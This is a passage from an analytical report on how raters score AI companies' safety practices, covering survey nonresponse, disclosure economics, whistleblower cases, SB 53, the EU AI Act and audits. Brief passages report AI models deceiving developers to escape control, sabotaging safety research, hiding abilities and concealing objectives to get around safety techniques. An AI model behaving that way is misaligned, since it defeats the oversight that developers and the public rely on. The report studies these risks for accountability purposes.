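Worst-case bounds are very wide for questions like these. One company reported that its staff agreements have clauses limiting some public disclosures, and another reported no such restrictions. The share of the nine companies with these clauses could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 89 per cent.

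Companies leave some questions blank for reasons other than refusal. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests, so it had no testers whose ties it could describe. In the whistleblowing section, a company could skip the remaining questions by indicating that it had no policy, that it preferred not to answer, or that nothing had changed since the previous year. All three options leave the same blanks, so only the option the company chose shows why it skipped the questions.

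A single blank in a section that a company otherwise completed is probably stronger evidence of a weakness than a missing questionnaire, since the company was clearly willing to spend time on the survey. The question about deadlines for whistleblowers' reports included an option for companies without any. A company with strict deadlines would have had a good reason to say so, while one without them might have preferred to leave the question blank. The person filling in the survey may also not have known the answer.

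### Trends

Changes in which companies answer can create a trend even if the companies' practices stay the same. The apparent rise in the AI Safety Index varies widely depending on which companies a reader includes.

| Average score | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that answered the survey | about 0.9 | 1.83 |
| All rated companies | about 1.2 | 1.27 |
| The six companies rated in both editions | about 1.2 | 1.63 |

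The 2024 averages are estimates based mostly on letter grades and could be up to 0.2 higher. The respondents' average doubled largely because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already scored higher than the first respondents, began to answer. The average for all rated companies barely changed, partly because the Future of Life Institute added DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which scored low. Comparing the same six companies in both years avoids both problems and suggests a moderate improvement. This comparison is still rough, because the institute used 42 indicators in 2024 and 37 in 2026.

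Missing answers can bias a comparison between years even when it covers the same companies. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 transparency indexes fell from an average of 55 points to 49, but by 2025 two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, had stopped writing their own reports. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues found that new information on an average of 16.6 indicators raised a company's score by 14.2 points. If writing reports had raised Anthropic's and Mistral's 2025 scores by 14.2 points each, the nine companies would have averaged 52, about halving the decline. This estimate probably overstates the effect for Anthropic, which still discussed its scores with Wan's team.

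## Why companies answer or stay silent

A company that ignores a questionnaire may be hiding a weakness, but it may also be too busy to answer, protecting a trade secret or indifferent to the rating. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, that of sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Their theory helps explain when silence is strong evidence of a weakness and when it is hardly evidence.

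### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a seller with something to hide can't protect itself by staying silent. Suppose five AI companies' safety practices deserve scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Readers know the scores but not which company has which. Each company can either prove its score at no cost or stay silent, and each wants readers to think as highly of it as possible.

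If all five stay silent, readers' best estimate for each is the average, 50. The company with 90 points gains 40 points by answering. The average for the other four then drops to 40, which makes silence less attractive for the next best company, and so on.

| Companies still silent | Readers' estimate for each | Company that gains most by answering |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 |
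| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

Eventually only the worst company is silent, and readers know its score anyway. Economists call this process unravelling. However, Anthropic didn't answer the first AI Safety Index survey in 2024 and still came first. At least one of the argument's conditions must therefore not hold for AI companies, so a rater can't safely assume the worst about a company that doesn't reply.

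### Where the argument fails

One condition is that answering doesn't harm the company. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure does harm, for instance by giving competitors useful information. Suppose the harm to each company is equivalent to losing 25 points. The companies with 90 and 70 still answer, but the one with 50 would be left with 25. It does better by joining the bottom two in silence, because readers put the silent companies at 30 on average. Silence is still a bad sign, but the company with 50 is much better than readers assume.

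A company may also stay silent because it doesn't have the information, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each of the scores 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and one of each pair has never measured its practices and can't prove that it hasn't. These five have to stay silent. The two companies that know they have 30 and 10 points can also benefit from silence, because readers can't tell the seven silent companies apart and estimate each one's score at about 41. Wan and colleagues' transparency index makes this harder on some indicators, such as energy use, where a company that lacks the figure can earn the point by saying who has it.

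The argument also assumes that readers are suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. A second player guessed the number, and the first earned more if the guess was higher. The first players mostly revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many of the second players weren't suspicious enough when they saw no number, so they guessed too high. On average, the first players had predicted this accurately.

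Jin and colleagues report this lack of suspicion when players didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of AI ratings rarely get such feedback, since they rarely learn what a silent company was withholding. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. The Future of Life Institute helps a little by including a row for survey responses in its scorecard.

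Finally, unravelling only happens if readers can believe the answers. If the company with 10 points can claim 90 without consequences, readers have no reason to believe any company that claims 90, and the best company gains nothing by answering. Raters of AI companies verify few answers, but they publish the answers they receive, so a lying company's own staff may contradict it. This may be why a company with poor practices would sometimes rather leave a question blank than give a false answer.

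### Evidence from health plans and restaurants

American health plans provide some of the best evidence on which companies stop disclosing. In the 1990s the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a non-profit, published quality scores for health maintenance organisations (HMOs), a common type of health insurer. The scores included measures such as how many children had been immunised. Each HMO chose every year whether to make its scores public.

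In a 2002 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Danny McCormick and colleagues examined whether low-scoring HMOs were more likely to stop disclosing their scores the following year. Of the 329 HMOs that disclosed in 1997, 161 (49 per cent) stopped in 1998. Of the 292 that disclosed in 1998, 67 (23 per cent) stopped in 1999. The odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for the lowest-scoring third as for the highest-scoring third in 1998, and 5.7 times as high in 1999. If a third of the highest-scoring group had stopped, odds 3.6 times as high would mean that nearly two thirds of the lowest-scoring group did. The 1999 figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 17.7.

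David Himmelstein, who co-wrote the study, warned that average published scores could improve even if care was getting worse, according to PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. The committee disputed the finding and called its system "effective", The Harvard Crimson reported. The system did keep attracting plans, since 130 of those that disclosed in 1998 were new. Some low scorers kept disclosing, and some high scorers withdrew. Withdrawal was a warning sign, but a patient who took it as proof of bad care would often have been wrong.

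From 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether the county posted their hygiene grades online. Ginger Jin, Benjamin Bederson and other colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* (2018) that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse grades generally disclosed less, but among those with an A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than the ones that had only just earned it. The researchers think some of the best restaurants stay silent because they don't need to prove themselves. Anthropic may have had the same reason for not answering in 2024, when it already had a reputation for safety, though it might also have had others.

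The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't show the health-plan pattern either. Of the 14 developers that wrote reports in 2024, the seven that did so again in 2025 had averaged 56 points in 2024 and the other seven had averaged 60, so low scorers were no more likely to leave. This is weaker evidence than the health-plan study, partly because the groups are so small. Some developers may also have had no choice about leaving, because Wan and colleagues excluded any that weren't companies or hadn't released a model in 2025.

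### The reasons AI companies give

Wan and colleagues report three reasons that unnamed companies gave for not taking part in the 2025 transparency index. Companies have other reasons for refusing to publish particular facts.

| Reason | Who gave it, and about what | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The team is too busy | A company that declined to write a transparency report | Answering is free |
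| It isn't an AI developer | Another company that declined | The company has the information |
| This kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses | A third company that declined | Answering is free (any cost is too high if readers don't matter to the company) |
| Confidential or proprietary information | OpenAI, on outside testers' results; Google DeepMind, on notifying governments | Answering is free |
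| Security | Anthropic and Google, on some transparency indicators | Answering is free |
| The field is changing fast and much is uncertain | Z.ai, on its unpublished plan for controlling advanced AI | The company has the information, at least in a settled form |

Most of these reasons come down to cost. Unsurprisingly, no company says it stays silent because readers won't think badly of it.

Lack of time is a believable reason for not writing a report on 100 indicators, but less so for skipping the AI Safety Index survey, which is mostly tick-boxes. It would also be more believable from a start-up than from Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia, which all declined.

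The company that doesn't see itself as an AI developer has a weaker excuse. The researchers contacted only companies that build prominent foundation models, so it presumably knows how it built its model.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest in the index, which doesn't fit the argument about business customers. IBM uses "enterprise-grade trust" to advertise its models to businesses. A company could reply that it gives its customers the information privately. That may be enough for the customers, but it doesn't help other people the model affects.

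Trade secrets are a better reason for silence, particularly about how companies build their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in computing power may see it as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it. IBM earned every point in this part of the index and disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million, but rivals at the frontier can't learn much from the budget of such a cheap model. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it, as Verrecchia's theory would predict.

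Wan and colleagues also think that companies fear lawsuits. A description of a model's training data could help copyright holders sue, and a report on the model's risks could help people sue if they are later harmed. The legal risk is greater for companies with more to hide, since a company that licensed all its data has less to fear from describing it. Silence about training data is therefore somewhat more suspicious than silence about the number of chips. But it is far from proof that a company has something to hide, because even a company that expects to win in court would rather not be sued.

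Unlike the other drawbacks of disclosure, security risks may affect the public as well as the company, so a rater concerned with safety shouldn't want every detail published. But these risks can't justify refusing to say whether safeguards exist.

These excuses don't explain every silence. The Future of Life Institute asked companies with an unpublished whistleblowing policy why they kept it private. Meta replied that all its staff can read the policy and that its code of conduct contains a summary, but neither fact explains why the full text is private. Meta knows what the policy says, and competitors or hackers could hardly use it. The conditions for unravelling nearly hold here, so a reader can reasonably suspect that the full text is less impressive than Meta's description of it. However, Meta may just be keeping the policy internal out of habit.

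### Pressure to answer

If readers are suspicious of silence, staying silent becomes more awkward for a company each time a competitor answers. In December 2025, Meta was the only one of the five American companies in the AI Safety Index that hadn't answered the survey (Kulp, 2025, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*). Meta answered the next survey, as we would expect from peer pressure, but xAI stopped answering and became the only American company that hadn't responded.

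Both companies had received a D in December 2025, so a bad grade may lead one company to explain itself and another to stop cooperating with the rater. Withdrawing helped xAI less than it had helped the health plans. An HMO that withdrew could keep its next score from the public, but the Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they cooperate, and it gave xAI a public F.

Ratings may put more pressure on companies to avoid the bottom than to reach the top. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 transparency index, all large and influential companies, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. Meta fits this explanation poorly, because its score had just dropped steeply.

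Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities, and less on industry-wide incentives. Among the six companies the index has rated every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, despite being ranked publicly, while AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. The new indicators probably don't explain such a complete reversal.

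Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half of the companies had taken part, after little or no interest at first, and said, "It shows that they care".

The claim about discussions is plausible. To say whether OpenAI has a written policy on notifying authorities about dangerous models, someone there had to find out, and may have asked why it has none. Similarly, Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal processes in 2024 to prepare their transparency reports. But Tegmark has an interest in the survey's success, and the article includes no example of a company changing a decision because of it. Companies may take part because they care about safety, or only because they care about their grade.

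### Better practice or better paperwork

The new facts in the 2024 transparency reports are good evidence that ratings lead companies to disclose more. More disclosure is the goal of a transparency rating, but for a safety rating it is valuable mainly if it leads to safer conduct, and the evidence that it does is much weaker.

Kulp reports that Tegmark cited Google's transparency about its whistleblowing policy as an example of how companies had improved. This improvement in disclosure may help employees who didn't know their rights, but it doesn't show that Google treats whistleblowers any better than before.

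The Future of Life Institute publishes a list of ways each company could improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some items mostly involve writing, such as publishing a safety framework. Others would require a company to change how it works. For example, the institute recommends that OpenAI prevent its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group and that xAI build a substantial safety team, though building such a team would take more than modest effort. A company that wanted a better grade with the least effort would start with the documents. Its gain would depend on the reviewers, who can refuse to reward a document they don't believe.

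A company can publish a fuller safety framework while weakening its commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by mid-2026. It also found that all of them except xAI had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Ratings may have done little to prompt the fuller frameworks, because American and European legal deadlines were also approaching, as the institute notes.

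Public reporting on health care quality improved care somewhat in some settings, perhaps because it motivated managers, but it didn't create the market of well-informed patients that its supporters had hoped for. When older Americans received report cards on their Medicare health plans, customer satisfaction ratings influenced which plans they joined, but the other published measures didn't. AI companies may likewise pay most attention to whatever their customers, investors and recruits notice, which is probably the overall grade.

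Paperwork has some value even if a company produces it only to improve its grade. An employee can cite a published whistleblowing policy in a dispute, and a journalist can compare a published promise with what the company later does. But a change in conduct that outsiders can confirm would be better evidence that ratings work. For example, if OpenAI reports in a later survey that outside testers now finish before a model is widely used inside the company, the testers will know whether that is true.

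## Checking company statements against press reports, legal duties and audits

A company writes both its documents and its questionnaire answers, so agreement between them proves little. Raters can seldom verify the answers themselves. Reporters, regulators and auditors can obtain evidence the company did not choose to publish, but reporters find only what somebody leaks or a court releases, and regulators and auditors keep much of what they learn confidential.

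### How raters use press reports

The Future of Life Institute prefers companies' own documents to news stories where it has both, and relies on investigative journalism for practices that companies haven't disclosed. Press reports matter most for its indicator on reporting culture, which covers how companies have treated staff who raised concerns. The institute recommends giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases, to reward companies that have reformed. Its criteria for good practice include having no credible retaliation case in that period, and having an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear.

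The institute also treats having few leaks as a good sign, because it may mean the company deals with problems internally. This inference is doubtful, since a company whose staff are afraid to talk will also have few leaks.

OpenAI's exit agreements show how well such fear can keep people quiet. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. No public document mentioned the agreement, and most people who knew about it had promised not to discuss it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, was one of the few who could talk about it, and he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

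Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. A few days later, Piper published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and told them they would keep their shares.

Altman may well have been right that OpenAI never used the clause, but an unused threat can still keep people silent. In the 2026 index, OpenAI's whistleblowing policy got 7 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, two months after Piper's reports.

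Piper's second report was so effective because readers could look at the documents, whereas other insider accounts are mainly opinion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In response, Anthropic pointed to its safety framework and its tests for dangerous capabilities. Coxon and Anthropic could both be right, because a company can test its models carefully and still be racing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but stressed that the risk from current models was low. His statement is good evidence of what some well-informed employees believe, but it doesn't describe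 a specific practice that a rater could score.

### Meta's policy and its former director

Meta had the sharpest conflict between policy and conduct in the 2026 AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic (5.7), Google (5.6) and OpenAI (5.4). The policy got full marks for the range of people it covers, for listing forbidden kinds of retaliation, and for protecting staff who report breaches of the company's safety framework. It scored 0 on protecting people who go to the media after other channels have failed, and 0 on stating that non-disparagement agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing.

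Sarah Wynn-Williams joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2011, became its director of global public policy, and was fired in 2017. She signed a severance agreement promising not to disparage the company and accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Mark Zuckerberg and other executives of cruel behaviour and describes efforts to win favour with Chinese officials.

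Meta took the dispute to an emergency arbitrator, who ruled that it had shown "a likelihood of success on the merits", as KQED reported. The arbitrator barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. According to her later complaint, which PPC Land describes, the arbitrator ruled without hearing her side.

In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to lift the gag order and cancel the severance agreement, which she says she signed under duress. She alleges in the lawsuit that Meta sent people to her public appearances to photograph her and record that she had said nothing about the company, according to Ortutay (2026), in *'Careless People' author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*. She also alleges that Meta objected to her sitting silently on a literary festival panel because the other panellists were critics of the company. Meta replied that her book is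 "divorced from reality" and that she was using the courts to sell it. The order was still in place in December, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*.

The institute's reviewers gave Meta a D+ for governance and said that its enforcement of the agreement and other attempts to suppress dissent had lowered the grade. OpenAI got a C, although its policy had scored only 0.7 points higher than Meta's. Some of the difference in grades may come from other indicators, such as company structure.

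Meta's policy contained a warning sign: it makes no exception for safety concerns in non-disparagement agreements, and Meta later enforced one. This weakness turned out to matter most, but it barely affected the policy's average score because it fell under only one of 29 sub-indicators. A perfect 10 on that sub-indicator would have raised the average only from 4.7 to about 5.0.

Even in this well-covered case, some details are unreliable. The institute's grading sheet calls the $50,000 per breach a fine, but Ortutay and PPC Land describe it as damages that Meta is seeking. Meta said an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement, which goes further than the emergency ruling KQED quotes. Wilkins writes that Wynn-Williams signed the agreement when she joined the company, but the lawsuit dates it to her departure. Raters scoring such a case should read the rulings and court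 filings as well as the news stories.

The case is limited evidence about AI safety because the book is about a social media company in the 2010s, and Meta might treat an engineer who reported a dangerous model to a regulator quite differently from someone who published a memoir. But what happened to Wynn-Williams probably discourages some engineers from speaking publicly, whatever the policy promises. Her lawyers at Selendy Gay (2026) also argue that Meta had publicly committed not to enforce non-disparagement agreements. If the court agrees, the case will show that Meta broke a public promise as well as undermining its policy.

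### More coverage, more bad news

Large and famous companies attract more reporters and have more employees who might complain. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Google DeepMind includes complaints by a British sales employee and a former director of Google's cloud business, both about a manager's conduct. Neither complaint was about AI safety, and an employer of Google's size will have disputes like these every year.

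The lack of recorded incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral is weaker evidence of good conduct than the same record would be at Google, because the three companies are far smaller and reporters in China have less freedom to investigate the first two. A count of incidents would therefore partly measure a company's size and how closely it is watched. Raters can reduce this bias by asking how the company treated safety concerns in each incident and by ignoring ordinary workplace disputes.

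Some incidents also have more than one possible explanation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. The institute cites the firing as a sign that OpenAI's record doesn't match its policy. But the order of events doesn't show why OpenAI fired Beiermeister, and reviewers had no access to the personnel file.

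### What the law makes companies disclose

Three sets of rules now require some of the disclosures that raters used to depend on companies to volunteer.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
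| What companies publish | Safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Broadly the same as in California | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents if needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| What regulators get in confidence | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents, generally within 72 hours | Full safety framework, model reports and serious incidents |
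| Highest penalty, including for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's strictest duties apply to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Latham & Watkins, their frameworks have to cover the security of unreleased model weights and the internal use of models, two subjects on which companies have often been silent. A company has to review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. It also has to justify the change. When xAI dropped its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in 2025, outsiders could notice only by comparing two versions of the document.

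A company can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore learn at least that the information exists, which they might not learn if the company had simply left it out.

Raters will get much less from the reports that companies send to the state. Companies have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the state will publish only anonymised summaries that combine all companies' incidents, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The first summaries are due in 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). Raters won't be able to use them to lower a particular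 company's grade.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company would not have to report a theft under this rule before then. It covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

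The EU also collects more than it publishes. Signing its Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, including the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its behaviour. OpenAI and Google signed, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither publishes its system prompts. The regulator may therefore have evidence that raters record as missing. The same could be true of Mistral, another signatory, which got an F for safety frameworks. If one of its models is powerful enough to fall under these rules, Mistral has to give the AI Office a framework even if it doesn't publish one.

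Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still applies to both, so they have to show in other ways that they meet the legal duties covered by the parts they didn't sign.

### Penalties and protection for employees

California forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. It could also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. The law requires companies to address certain subjects but lets them choose most of the thresholds and safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies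 write the standards they are judged by.

The Californian penalty is small for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), or about $1 million every eight minutes. At that rate, an EU fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, so the EU's rules are a much stronger deterrent if the Commission is willing to use them. In California, penalties for repeated violations could add up, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety might harm it more than the fine.

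SB 53 may also produce more evidence from insiders. It bars companies from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Large developers have to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whistleblowers monthly updates. If an employee shows evidence of retaliation, the employer has to prove that it had a legitimate reason for its action.

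These protections cover employees whose work is to assess or manage safety risks. They don't cover disclosures to journalists, and they would not have helped Wynn-Williams, whose job was public policy and who published a book. The evidence that protected employees disclose will mostly go to the authorities, and raters may never see it.

### Alleged breaches by OpenAI

Weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity rating under its safety framework. The framework provides for safeguards against such a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

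OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework. It said these safeguards are necessary only if a model with high hacking ability can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report.

The dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project is mostly about what the framework means. OpenAI may always have intended its reading, but it published the clarification with the model that needed it, which looks self-serving. Even under that reading, outsiders would need OpenAI's test results to judge how independently the model could work. The attorney general could demand such evidence. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the Midas Project can't sue OpenAI under it. No penalty appears to have followed.

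A second dispute began in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have reached "critical" hacking ability. At that level, the company's framework requires more safeguards before development continues. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, read the framework the same way. Both know the policy well, but they had not examined the model, and both work for groups that campaign for stricter rules. Encode's founder also sits on the AI Safety Index's review panel, so raters should not count her grade and Calvin's criticism as fully independent evidence.

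In August OpenAI called for California's law to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. The change of position is little help in judging whether OpenAI complied in February or July.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States can be liable to investors if its prospectus contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important. Anthropic's prospectus, released in October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The State of AI argues that this liability makes the warnings different from Anthropic's earlier ones, which had few downsides for the company and helped its image as the safety-conscious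 one.

Liability doesn't make every warning informative, though. Most of the risk section describes what could happen, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue over a danger that a company failed to mention, so its lawyers have good reason to mention every one. A rater can learn almost nothing from the length of the list about how well the company guards against those dangers.

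Statements about the present are more useful. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. A company is unlikely to invent such admissions while trying to sell shares. These disclosures bear directly on how safely Anthropic uses its models internally, a subject on which the AI Safety Index has little evidence. The index's latest edition could not use them because the institute stopped collecting evidence for it in June.

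Two critics think the prospectus still leaves out too much. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about risks to people other than investors. This is mostly because the disclosure rules protect people who buy shares. A weak whistleblowing policy might matter a lot to a safety rater but be too minor to count as material to an investor.

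However, securities law also applies to companies that ignore questionnaires. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, but its owner, SpaceX, had to describe its risks in its own filing, which spent 38 of its more than 250 pages on them. Companies that don't sell shares to the public, such as Mistral, have no equivalent duty.

### What audits could confirm

Press reports and prospectuses do not give outsiders regular access to a company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors this access so that they can verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison matters because a company can accurately describe a bad policy.

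The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly a particular AI system, over a limited period | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well | Proposed as a near-term goal |
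| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | The full range of relevant systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification strong enough to rule out significant deception | The same full range | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers, which they define as those no more than about a year behind the best models, and AAL-2 for the leaders. Depending on the level, auditors might need to examine a model's internals and training process, how the company divides its computing power, and records of management decisions. They might also need to interview staff.

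Z.ai, for example, only ticked a box to claim that it had successfully tested an emergency return to an earlier model. An auditor at AAL-1 could ask for the test report and check whether it supports the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview the engineers and look at the system's logs, which would probably expose an exaggeration. A company that had forged its logs and coached its engineers might still deceive the auditor, and the two highest levels are meant to catch this.

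Audits could also cover contracts. Auditors who read a modest sample of OpenAI's signed exit agreements before 2024 would have found its threat to take back shares, even if every former employee had kept quiet. Auditors could check how quickly a company dealt with whistleblowers' reports, whereas its policy gives only the deadlines. Under a confidentiality agreement, they could inspect how a company protects its model weights and publish only whether the protection works, so that thieves don't learn the details.

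In interviews, however, staff who fear their employer may not trust an auditor it invited in, and a few weeks of access may reveal little about a company's culture. Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. A rating published twice a year could easily cite an audit that no longer applies.

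### Independence and cost

Auditors who depend on fees from the companies they examine have the same reason to be lenient as paid testers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and to observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for the most lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A body similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and governments would approve its standards.

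Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already test AI systems or might benefit from a larger audit market, such as Apollo Research, METR and the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason to want the supervising body to be independent of them too, although it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and they have experience that other researchers lack.

An audit would require auditors' fees, secure facilities and a lot of time from staff who know the systems, which is a heavier burden for a small developer than for Google. If audits stay voluntary, raters could therefore be unable to tell whether an unaudited company is hiding something or just has less money, as with long questionnaires. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required yearly audits, but legislators removed that requirement, so companies there only have to report the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

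Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and large customers, including governments, will push companies to accept audits. An insurer that pays for accidents would want to know how well a company controls its models. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers may therefore have more reason to audit ordinary risks, such as faulty code or stolen data, than the largest risks, which they would refuse to cover or cover only up to a limit.

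### How companies report outside tests today

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. Companies that grant more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. These companies can influence when testers start, what they examine and what they publish. Readers often can't tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

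In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and one noted that even Anthropic had "no independent audit". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does provide for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and covers how it selects reviewers and what access they get. These reviews could come closer to an audit than ordinary model testing does, because they examine the company's own account of its risks. Their value will depend on how much the reviewers see and whether they can publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes.

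A tester's name in a system card is weak evidence unless readers know the terms of the test, such as how long it lasted and whether the company could block publication. Testers could publish most of these terms themselves, unless their contracts forbid it.

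## Rules for scoring silence and combining sources

A rater has to decide which evidence counts towards a score and what to enter when there is no evidence. Raters often settle both questions with one rule, such as "no public document, no points", but they could answer each separately. Firms that rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, mostly for investors, have tried nearly all the available rules, some of them on more than ten thousand companies. Raters of AI companies can learn from these firms, although a rule that works for thousands of companies may not work for a group of nine.

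### Three companies under ten rules

The invented companies Alder and Birch follow the same seven of ten practices but have published documents on only three of them. Cedar follows five and has published documents on all of them. Only Alder answers the rater's questionnaire, where it reports its other four practices.

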